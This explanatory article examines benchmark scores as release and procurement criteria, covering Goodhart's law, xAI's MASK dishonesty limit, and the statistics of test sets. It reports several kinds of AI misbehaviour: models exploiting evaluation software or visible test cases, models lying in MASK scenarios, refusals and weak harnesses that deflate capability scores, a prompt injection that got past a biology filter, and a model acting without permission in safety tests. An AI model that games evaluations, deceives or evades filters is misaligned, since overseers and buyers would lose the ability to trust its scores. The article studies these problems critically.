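# Public benchmark scores as release and procurement criteria for AI models

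## Benchmarks, test sets and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or bugs in real software, and the result is usually one number per model, such as the percentage of tasks it solved. Researchers built benchmarks to track progress, but AI developers, companies and governments now also rely on the scores when deciding whether to release, certify or buy a model. Once these decisions depend on a score, people have reasons to raise it that have little to do with improving the model. Social scientists described the same problem in economic policy and schools decades ago, and it is usually called Goodhart's law.

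### How a model gets its score

Most of these models are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produce text one fragment at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Later, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and they also have it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever behaviour earned a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly. When training ends, the developer fixes the parameters, and anyone with access to the model can measure its performance.

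Suppose a free software library for handling dates rejects 29 February even in leap years. A user reports the bug, and the maintainers fix it and add tests, small programs that check that the library now accepts 29 February 2024 and still rejects 29 February 2023. A benchmark builder can turn this into a task by giving a model the unrepaired library and the user's report and asking it to write its own fix. A grading program then runs the maintainers' tests, and the model earns the point if they all pass.

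A few hundred such tasks make up a test set, the particular list of items that yields the score. The harness is everything through which the evaluator runs and grades the model: the software, the prompts, the tools and the settings. A harness that lets the model run its code and try again will usually produce a higher score than one that allows a single attempt, so a score belongs to a model and a harness together. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. (Most leaderboards use a fixed test set, though Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes.)

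A buyer wants a model that will repair the bugs its own programmers meet next year. Those bugs, together with how often each kind occurs, make up the target distribution, and the test set stands in for it. The test items may differ from the buyer's bugs, for example because they are older or come from another programming language. The grading of a single item may also accept an incorrect repair. In the 29 February example, a model could treat every fourth year as a leap year. Its repair would pass both tests but fail in 2100, which is not a leap year.

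### Why fixed public test sets became standard

The obvious alternatives to a public benchmark are to have experts judge a model's work or to try the model with real staff. Both take weeks, and two panels of experts may disagree. A public test set with an automatic grader costs little more to run than the computing time. Because the items and scoring rule stay the same, a developer can compare this year's model with one that a competitor scored two years ago, and outsiders can rerun the test to check a developer's claim.

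*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) criticizes the field's reliance on task scores but acknowledges that without benchmarks the pace of AI development would be harder to detect, reproduce or communicate. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, calls benchmarks indispensable. It lists MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises) among the foundational ones.

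The features that make a fixed test set convenient also make it easy to target, because everyone who builds a model knows what the items look like and how the grader works. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin write that developers optimise for a benchmark directly or indirectly as it gains influence, and that it may come to measure how familiar models are with its structure.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

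The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975 at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that he was discussing monetary targeting, then a new doctrine, which held that a government should steer the economy by controlling the growth of the money supply. The doctrine relied on statistical relations that economists had found in past data between the money supply and other quantities, such as spending. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

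This is a narrower and more technical claim than the one most people know. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are genuine, not flukes of the data. But they depend on the institutions in force while the data accumulated. When banks and borrowers face a new rule, they change their habits, and the relation that described their old habits may no longer hold.

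The popular version of Goodhart's law came two decades later from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and gave the law the wording now commonly quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The commentary *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart was not warning against targets in general, and that his job made such a warning very unlikely.

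Strathern's example is closer to AI benchmarks than Goodhart's money supply is. She observed that the more universities come to expect an upper second-class degree of their students, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another. Something similar has happened to many benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the leading models' scores had bunched together and the benchmark no longer separated them well. Scores can bunch simply because models improve, so saturation does not establish that anyone targeted the test.

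Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell was formulating by about 1969, probably predates Goodhart's. Campbell held that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's covers this harm to the process itself. One of Campbell's cases was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to undereducated children and were paid according to the gains in the children's test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test.

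The three statements have different implications for AI benchmarks. Goodhart's implies that a correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness among past models may fail among models whose developers were trying to reach a given score. Strathern's implies that a benchmark stops separating better models from worse ones once it becomes a target. Campbell's implies that development work will also shift towards whatever the test rewards, at the expense of qualities it leaves out.

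### Four mechanisms behind the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which Garrabrant first proposed in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In the paper's set-up, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, and accepts every option for which *M* ≥ *c*. This fits a benchmark closely if *G* is the AI model's success rate on the target distribution, *M* is its benchmark score and *c* is the pass mark, the minimum score at which an institution accepts a model.

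The *regressional* variant needs no misbehaviour at all. If *M* equals *G* plus random noise, then whoever selects for a high *M* selects partly for lucky noise. Imagine candidate models whose true success rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points, while luck with the particular test items adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow normal distributions, the expected success rate of a model that scored *m* is

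60 + [4² / (4² + 2²)] × (*m* − 60),

so a model that scored 70 has an expected success rate of 68. On a benchmark, in other words, the winner's score will tend to overstate how well the winner does on fresh tasks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks that this form seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate on new evidence, supplies the correction. Garrabrant adds that the highest scorer remains the best choice when nothing else is wrong.

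In the *extremal* variant, the relation between proxy and goal holds over the observed range but not beyond it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to an approximation that was good enough in the ordinary range or to a real change in how things work past some point. Benchmark scores might track usefulness up to 80%, for example, with further gains coming only from items with odd wording or faulty tests. The correction for luck does not help here, because it works only if the old relation still holds.

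Pushing *M* higher may be pointless or may make matters worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases the weak and the strong Goodhart's law. They prove that which case applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tails are long. Intuitively, if very large discrepancies are fairly common, an extremely high *M* is more likely to reflect one of them than an extremely high *G*. Their analysis concerns the limit as optimisation continues, whereas a percentage score stops at 100, so it is at best a rough guide for benchmarks.

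*Causal* Goodhart effects arise when someone intervenes on the score. Skill normally produces high scores, but an intervention can raise the score without improving the skill. Manheim and Garrabrant's crudest example is a teacher who alters grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies optimising a model against a learned stand-in for quality, gives a subtler one. If informative answers happen to be long, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a developer can train a model on a benchmark's format, or on the test items themselves, and get a higher score without a matching gain on the target distribution. The risk arises when developers use the score to shape the model. Garrabrant notes that choosing among finished algorithms by their results on test inputs cannot cause this particular problem, because the choice does not change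 how any of them performs.

In the *adversarial* variant, another party knows the metric and has its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. With benchmarks, the other party is most often a vendor who knows the buyer's pass mark and tunes a model to clear it. It can also be the model itself, if it finds a way to make the grading program report a false success. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak for adversarial strategies but cautioned that later ones might not be. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on leading models that have since exploited the evaluation software or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task.

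*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* considers the "adversarial" category too broad to be of much use and doubts that the original law was about anything like the regressional variant. That doubt seems fair, because in the numerical example above the relation between score and success rate does not collapse or even change. The only mistake is to take the top score at face value. Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original observation.

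The variants are also hard to tell apart from outside. If a model solves 70% of a test set but 50% of a company's own bugs, its test score might reflect luck or training aimed at the test, or the company's bugs might be harder. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four categories as possible explanations, each of which needs evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom.

### A score as evidence and a score as a condition

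A model that repairs 350 of the 500 bugs in a test set scores 70%. A reader who treats that score as evidence uses it to estimate how the model will do on bugs outside the test set. If the 500 bugs are a random sample from the target distribution, and nobody built or chose the model with those bugs in mind, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points, and the success rate on new bugs probably lies between 66% and 74%. If those assumptions look doubtful, the reader can discount the score or look for other tests. Published comparisons often omit even the sampling error. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Uncertainty about how the model reached its answers is usually larger than the sampling error. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a model may answer correctly through robust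 reasoning or a memorised pattern, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish the two.

Suppose a buyer writes the same number into a contract, requiring the model to score at least 70% on this test set. Any model that reaches 70% meets the condition, however it does so. A program that stored the 500 accepted repairs would get a perfect score but could repair nothing else. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves on the same grounds, and their defence had some merit under the wording of their agreement. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

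The buyer presumably chose 70% because earlier models with that score repaired bugs well, but the developers of those models had no such clause to satisfy. Whether 70% indicates the same ability in the next model depends on how its developer reached that score, which the contract does not restrict. The buyer could instead require a success rate on new bugs drawn from the target distribution, which a model could not achieve with a stored list of repairs.

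## How benchmark scores decide releases and purchases

An institution can write a minimum score into a contract, such as 70% on a named test set. It can also rank models by score, require developers to disclose their scores, or impose extra duties on any model that scores above a threshold. Each arrangement gives developers a different reason to raise or lower their scores.

There is only fairly weak evidence that public benchmark scores decide releases and purchases, rather than just accompanying decisions made for other reasons. xAI, which makes the Grok models, published the clearest release rule, but it released models on both sides of its own limit. For purchases, the main evidence is buyers' own accounts of their habits.

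### Four uses of a score

A developer benefits from reaching a pass mark but not from exceeding it. If a buyer requires 70%, raising a model's score from 69% to 71% may win the contract, while raising it from 75% to 85% makes no difference to whether the model qualifies. Developers therefore have the most to gain from raising the scores of models just below the pass mark, where a different prompt or a second run may be enough to reach it.

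When models are ranked, a developer in second place gains by overtaking the leader, however high both scores already are. If buyers look only at the order, a half-point lead helps as much as a five-point lead. A developer can also earn a high rank with a model that customers never receive, as Meta did when it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena.

A rule that requires developers to disclose scores does not penalize them for bad ones, although customers and journalists may. Developers usually still choose which benchmarks to run and under what settings, so the easiest way to look good is to report results selectively.

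When a high score triggers regulation or safeguards, developers have an incentive to score lower. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, lists capability thresholds among their shared components. These are levels at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. For example, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's description of the model and its test results, reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts scored 22%. xAI added filters against bioweapons-related requests because of the model's biological capabilities. It judged its models much weaker than human professionals at hacking, and considered its ordinary policy of refusing criminal requests sufficient for that risk.

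A developer that wants to avoid such measures gains from a low score, which it could get by testing with a weak harness, giving the model too little time, or leaving on the safeguards that make the model refuse. Results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models write working exploits for known software flaws, show how much safeguards can lower a score. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI is a newer name for xAI) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, because the model refused to attempt the exploits. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists the same model at 78.1%, using a result without safeguards. The company explained the zero in a footnote, so this was not deception, but a regulator who saw only the first figure might conclude that Opus 4.8 cannot write exploits.

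Outsiders also need to know where the threshold lies. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the company's safety thresholds for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the virology test and 90.0% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The card cites xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) for these thresholds, but that policy gives no numbers for them, so a reader cannot tell how close the model came.

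### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the company published on 20 August, made a score on a public benchmark a condition of release. To deploy a system, xAI required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced this test to measure honesty separately from accuracy, because a model can give a false answer without lying if it does not know the true one.

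MASK works in three steps. The evaluator first puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. Imagine, for instance, that the model has to act as a press officer for a company whose product has failed a safety test, and a journalist asks about the test. The evaluator then asks about the same facts in a separate, neutral setting, to find out what the model believes. Finally, the evaluator compares the two. In xAI's calculation,

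dishonesty rate = (questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it) / (all questions).

Under this definition, evasive answers are not lies, and neither are false answers from a model whose stated beliefs vary from one neutral question to the next. A developer could therefore lower a model's lying rate by training it to evade awkward questions, which customers may or may not want.

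xAI adopted the limit as a safeguard against losing control of its models, on the view that a tendency to deceive may raise that risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the danger that an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. That may go a little too far, since people would find it harder to supervise a model that readily lies to them. But the limit was a very lenient one. Out of 1,000 questions, a model could lie on 499 and pass.

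xAI's cards report the following rates.

| Model | Date of card | Setting | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | prompt includes honesty instructions | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | no coding harness | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | with reasoning | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | with reasoning | 49% |
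| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | without reasoning | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | single agent, modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | MASK with new grading | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | MASK with new grading | 1.90% |

Six days after xAI published the limit, its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it by more than 20 points. xAI released the model anyway. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but xAI's criterion applied to "system deployment" without distinguishing coding models from others. xAI also acknowledges in the card that customers can use the model for general chat.

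Grok 4 Fast's score depended on how xAI ran the model, and the criterion did not specify which setting counted. Users can run the model with or without a reasoning stage before it answers, and it met the limit only with reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports the effect of adding a few sentences about truthfulness to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. The rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. xAI left these sentences out of the prompt it deployed, but advised developers who especially need truthful answers to add such instructions and keep reasoning on.

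Grok 4.1 passed by one point in its reasoning mode, a margin smaller than the sampling error on 1,000 questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with lowering the rate, though both of the model's results are worse than Grok 4's. xAI does not appear to have been optimising hard for MASK. The experiment with Grok 4 Fast had already shown that a short addition to the prompt could produce a comfortable pass in reasoning mode. The limit seems to have had little effect on how xAI trained the model or whether it released it.

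The 2025 framework also had a second numerical condition, based on a private test. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Here too the result could depend on the setting. On an internal set of restricted prompts, the filter that xAI deployed with Grok 4.1 missed 3% of the biology prompts in ordinary use. It missed 20% when the testers added a prompt injection, text designed to hijack a model's instructions. (The model itself may have refused some of the prompts that got past the filter.)

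xAI ran and graded these tests itself. In the Grok 4.1 card xAI disclosed that earlier cards had mistakenly reported refusal results for English prompts alone, although the test set covered six languages. A customer could at least try to repeat the MASK measurement, because the benchmark is public, but could not do the same for the internal sets.

### How xAI dropped the limit

xAI kept the MASK rule unchanged in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of 30 December. After that the test changed before the rule did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK and does not describe the modification. It sets this result beside Grok 4's 43% and calls the new model significantly more honest. That may be true, but the comparison mixes a change of model with a change of test. xAI gave no rate at all for the mode in which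 several Grok agents work together, because running MASK requires changes to the system prompt that interfere with the agents' instructions.

For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the company used MASK-Rectified, its name for a version that no longer counts a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this correction, because an actor who speaks a villain's lines is not lying, and a model told to play a press officer may be doing something similar. But the cards give only the corrected rates for these two models, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop from 27% to below 1% came from the new grading. This matters because a lenient definition of role-play could excuse much of the behaviour that MASK was built to catch.

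By then xAI had dropped its pass mark. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", and the framework of 30 June 2026 does not mention MASK or set any numerical limit. xAI still requires evaluations before public release, but its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluation methods were.

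The new approach lets people use their judgement to discount a score they have reason to distrust. The disadvantage is that outsiders can no longer point to a model that failed, whereas before anyone could see that a score of 71.9% was above the 50% threshold.

The cards show that the MASK limit did not decide every release, since xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score above it. The limit may still have stopped a release that nobody outside the company knows about, because xAI would probably never have published a card for a model it held back.

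### Releases decided by unpublished tests

A developer can also use unpublished internal tests to decide whether to release a model. For example, a company might cancel a planned launch after finding in safety tests that the model keeps doing things it has no permission to do.

Giving up a planned launch is expensive, so the company would probably have taken the results seriously. It would also have little reason to inflate a score that no customer or competitor will see, though an internal team that wanted to launch might. But outsiders could not check how far the model fell short or whether the tests resembled real use. Even a well-documented case of this kind would show that testing can decide a release, but it would not support using public benchmarks in particular.

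### Purchases by the US government

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, issued M-25-22, its guidance on buying AI. The memorandum directs agencies to test the systems vendors propose before awarding a contract, as far as practicable, so that they understand what each system can and cannot do. It does not prescribe a particular benchmark or minimum score. Each agency decides what to test, which data to use, and how good a result has to be.

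This leaves room for very different practices. An agency that wants a model to summarise benefit claims could run a public reading test. It could also have each model summarise several hundred of the agency's own past claims and ask experienced staff to grade the summaries. The past claims are much closer to the work the model would do, and if the agency has kept them confidential, no vendor can have trained a model on them. But this takes staff time and care with personal data, and an agency under pressure may decide it is not practicable.

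OMB memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, covers large language models and relies mainly on disclosure. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in the government's AI systems. When agencies buy a model, they must apply two principles that OMB calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. To judge compliance, they collect documents from the vendor, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card. The card may include benchmark scores, but OMB lets agencies decide how much more information to request and how to interpret it. A vendor with ten results could therefore present only the best four unless the agency asks for the rest.

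Neither memorandum makes a public benchmark score a condition of purchase, though an agency could add that condition to its own call for bids. The memoranda set out what agencies must do, but only the records of individual contracts could show whether a score ever changed who won.

### Purchases by companies

The best-known evidence on corporate buyers is *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of chief information officers, the executives responsible for a company's computing. The firm reports that buyers use external benchmarks as a first filter, then choose among the remaining models based on their own tests and their developers' experience.

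Benchmark scores can decide a purchase even when the buyer uses them only to choose which models to test. Suppose a software company ranks twelve models by their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug repairs, and tries the top three on its own code. The fourth-ranked model loses the contract even if it would have repaired the company's bugs best. An inflated score helps a model a great deal at this stage by getting it onto the shortlist, but helps much less once the company can see how each model handles its code. The company's tests therefore protect it against choosing a poor model with a high score, but it can still overlook a good model whose score was modest.

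The survey is weak evidence about how often this happens. It relies on executives' accounts of their own habits, and an executive may mention a benchmark because it is easier to defend in a meeting than a colleague's recommendation. A stronger study would track actual purchases and compare models that narrowly made a shortlist with models that narrowly missed it.

a16z also has a financial interest in the market it describes. It has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI, all of which sell models to companies. It is an investor in LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, as well. None of this shows that the answers are wrong, but a16z benefits if buyers take leaderboards seriously, and independent confirmation would be worth having.

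### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several places but sets no minimum benchmark score. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other measurement methods. The obligations for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

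Article 15 thus requires providers to disclose scores and to meet a minimum level of performance that nobody has yet expressed as a number. Technical standards could later set that number. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If such a standard named a fixed test set and a minimum score, that score would be close to a legal pass mark for a whole class of products.

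Article 51 of the EU AI Act makes benchmarks a possible trigger for regulation. It classifies a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task, as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to assess with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Developers of models classified this way must also evaluate them and test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

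In practice the Act relies more on the amount of computation used in training than on benchmark scores. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Benchmark results and other capability evaluations are one criterion. Others include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users.

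Training compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but it is harder to manipulate as a trigger than benchmark scores, because a developer can make a capable model score badly by letting it refuse questions but cannot undo the computation used to train it. A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold may still argue to the Commission that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and poor results on capability benchmarks would be obvious evidence to submit. The Commission would then need to know whether the developer had tested the model in a way that showed its full capabilities.

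## A fixed test set compared with a sampled distribution

A buyer can require a model to fix 70% of 500 published bugs, which is a fixed-set requirement, or 70% of the bugs its own programmers will report, which is a distribution requirement.

### The two requirements in symbols

Let *D* be the target distribution, and let *f* be the model as the buyer will run it, harness included. A grader judges each output acceptable or unacceptable. A distribution requirement is then

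P[*f*(*x*) is acceptable] ≥ 1 − ε, where *x* is a random draw from *D*.

Here ε is the failure rate the buyer will tolerate, so a required success rate of 70% means ε = 0.3. Common inputs count for more than rare ones, so a kind of bug that makes up 20% of reports has twenty times the weight of one that makes up 1%.

A fixed-set requirement names a list *S* of *n* inputs and a pass mark τ:

(number of inputs in *S* with an acceptable output) / *n* ≥ τ.

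Anyone with access to the model can check the fixed-list requirement by running the model on the list, but nobody can compute the probability in the distribution requirement exactly, because most of the inputs have not occurred yet. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call the failure rate over the distribution *D* the "true error" and the failure rate on a training list the "empirical error". They stress that whoever trains the model does not know *D* and sees only examples from it.

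A contract should define *f* as the whole system, including the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 benchmarks on which models use tools for multi-step tasks. It reports how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences rather than the circumstances of the test. This share was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. If the contract names only the model, the vendor's test result may therefore be a poor guide to the model's performance in the buyer's harness.

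### A lookup table of the answers

A program that stores an acceptable answer to each input in *S*, and prints nothing for any other input, meets the fixed-set requirement at any pass mark. Its success rate on *D* is the probability that a random draw from *D* is one of the stored inputs. For next year's bugs that probability is practically zero, and exactly zero if none of the listed bugs can recur.

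The same kind of program can pass any finite list, because a fixed-set requirement does not constrain behavior on inputs outside *S*. If the buyer doubles the list from 500 bugs to 1,000, the vendor needs a table twice as long. A longer list is a better safeguard only if it covers a substantial part of *D*, which is unrealistic when almost every bug report is new.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the point with papayas. Their predictor remembers which papayas in its sample were tasty and declares every other papaya not tasty. It makes no errors on the sample but is wrong about half of all new papayas, because in their example half of them are tasty. (It gets the other half right only because its default answer happens to fit them. A bug-repairing program has no default answer that would work half the time.)

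A real model may combine memory with skill. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the list and solves the remaining items at its ordinary success rate *q*. Its expected score is

*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*.

A model that repairs 50% of new bugs and has memorised 40% of the test set scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell this model from one that repairs 70% of new bugs and has memorised none of the test set.

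### When a score on *S* is evidence about *D*

A score on a list can still be good evidence about *D* if three conditions hold. The items in *S* must be a random sample from *D*. They must also be independent of the model, meaning nobody used them to build or choose it. And *D* must be the distribution of items the model receives in use. Ordinary practice in AI development can break each condition.

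Benchmark builders rarely take a random sample, since they need items that are easy to collect and grade. They may take bugs from public projects, keep those with usable tests, and discard reports that annotators find unclear, even though programmers at the buyer's company have to deal with unclear reports too.

Small differences in such filtering can change scores a lot. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, using images from the original sources and closely following the original procedures. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on the old ImageNet set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so the margin of error was about one point.

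To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)].

*L* is the error rate, *S*′ is the new test set, and *D*′ is the population it was drawn from. The first bracket measures how far developers have fitted their models to the old test set. The middle bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the last is the chance variation in the new sample. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If fitting to the test were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their developers had had more opportunity to tune them against the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they recovered almost the original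 accuracies when they used only the easiest candidate images.

This sensitivity is a serious problem for a pass mark. A rule that required 75% would have accepted the best model on the old test set and rejected it on the new one. More broadly, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that rankings of image models carry over from one dataset to another, but absolute scores do not, even when the datasets are similar. Such benchmarks are therefore better for ranking models than for certifying that a model reaches a given success rate. The essay warns that even rankings are less reliable for language models, because a worse model may have had more practice on similar questions.

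Developers break independence when they train on the test items, tune a model's settings against them, or test many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The essay recounts that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory required that they be kept secret. Outside evaluators usually do not know whether a model was trained on them. Keeping the items secret is one remedy, though it does not make them representative. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets.

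Buyers break the last condition when they use a test of one kind of work to judge models for another, or keep using old test items after the work has changed. Hardy and colleagues caution that even if a model succeeds on new tasks like a benchmark's, the benchmark may not represent real use. Still, a modest change in the inputs can lower a model's success rate only by a limited amount. Suppose a model repairs 80% of the bugs in *D*, and next year 10% of bugs are of a new kind while the rest are like those in *D*. Even if the model repairs none of the new kind, it will repair 72% of all bugs (0.9 × 80%).

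### Margins of error for one model

Even when all three conditions hold, a score depends on which items happened to be in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of independent draws strays far from its expected value. For a score on *n* items,

P(|score − true success rate| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

If the right-hand side is 5% and *n* is 500, then *t* = √(ln 40 / 1000) ≈ 0.061. The margin is about 6 points in either direction, whatever the true success rate. For a score of 70%, the standard error gives a narrower margin of about 4 points because it uses an approximation that works well for scores in this range.

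A model that scores exactly 70% on 500 fresh bugs may still have a true success rate below 70%. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 70%, it would have to score about 73.5%, or 75.5% by the more cautious Hoeffding calculation. A distribution requirement needs a rule like this for deciding from a sample whether a model passes, because the parties can never observe the success rate itself.

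Close results are especially hard to interpret. Suppose a rule limits some bad behaviour to under 50%, as xAI's limit on lying did, and a model shows the behaviour on 49% of 1,000 questions. The standard error is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points, which is more than the distance to the limit. A model with a true rate of 51% would get a result of 49% or lower about 11% of the time. If the rule concerns only those 1,000 questions, the model has passed. If it concerns questions in general, 49% is weak evidence that the model complies.

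Testing for rare failures requires much larger samples. If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent draws is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. A buyer therefore needs about 3,000 draws without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1%. At the same confidence, a perfect score on 500 items shows only that the rate is under 0.6%. If the buyer allows one failure, the 0.1% threshold requires about 4,700 draws.

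Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many good models. A model that fails on 0.05% of inputs, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 draws. Manufacturers face the same trade-off in acceptance sampling, where they judge a batch of goods by testing a few items. The grader must also be accurate. If an AI judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 draws with no detected failures support only the claim that the failure rate is under 0.2%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for correcting for an imperfect judge in this kind of test.

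All these calculations assume independent draws, but benchmark items often come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. With Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping. About 1,000 independent questions would give the larger figure. Bugs from the same software library are probably related similarly.

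Published margins of error may be too small for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

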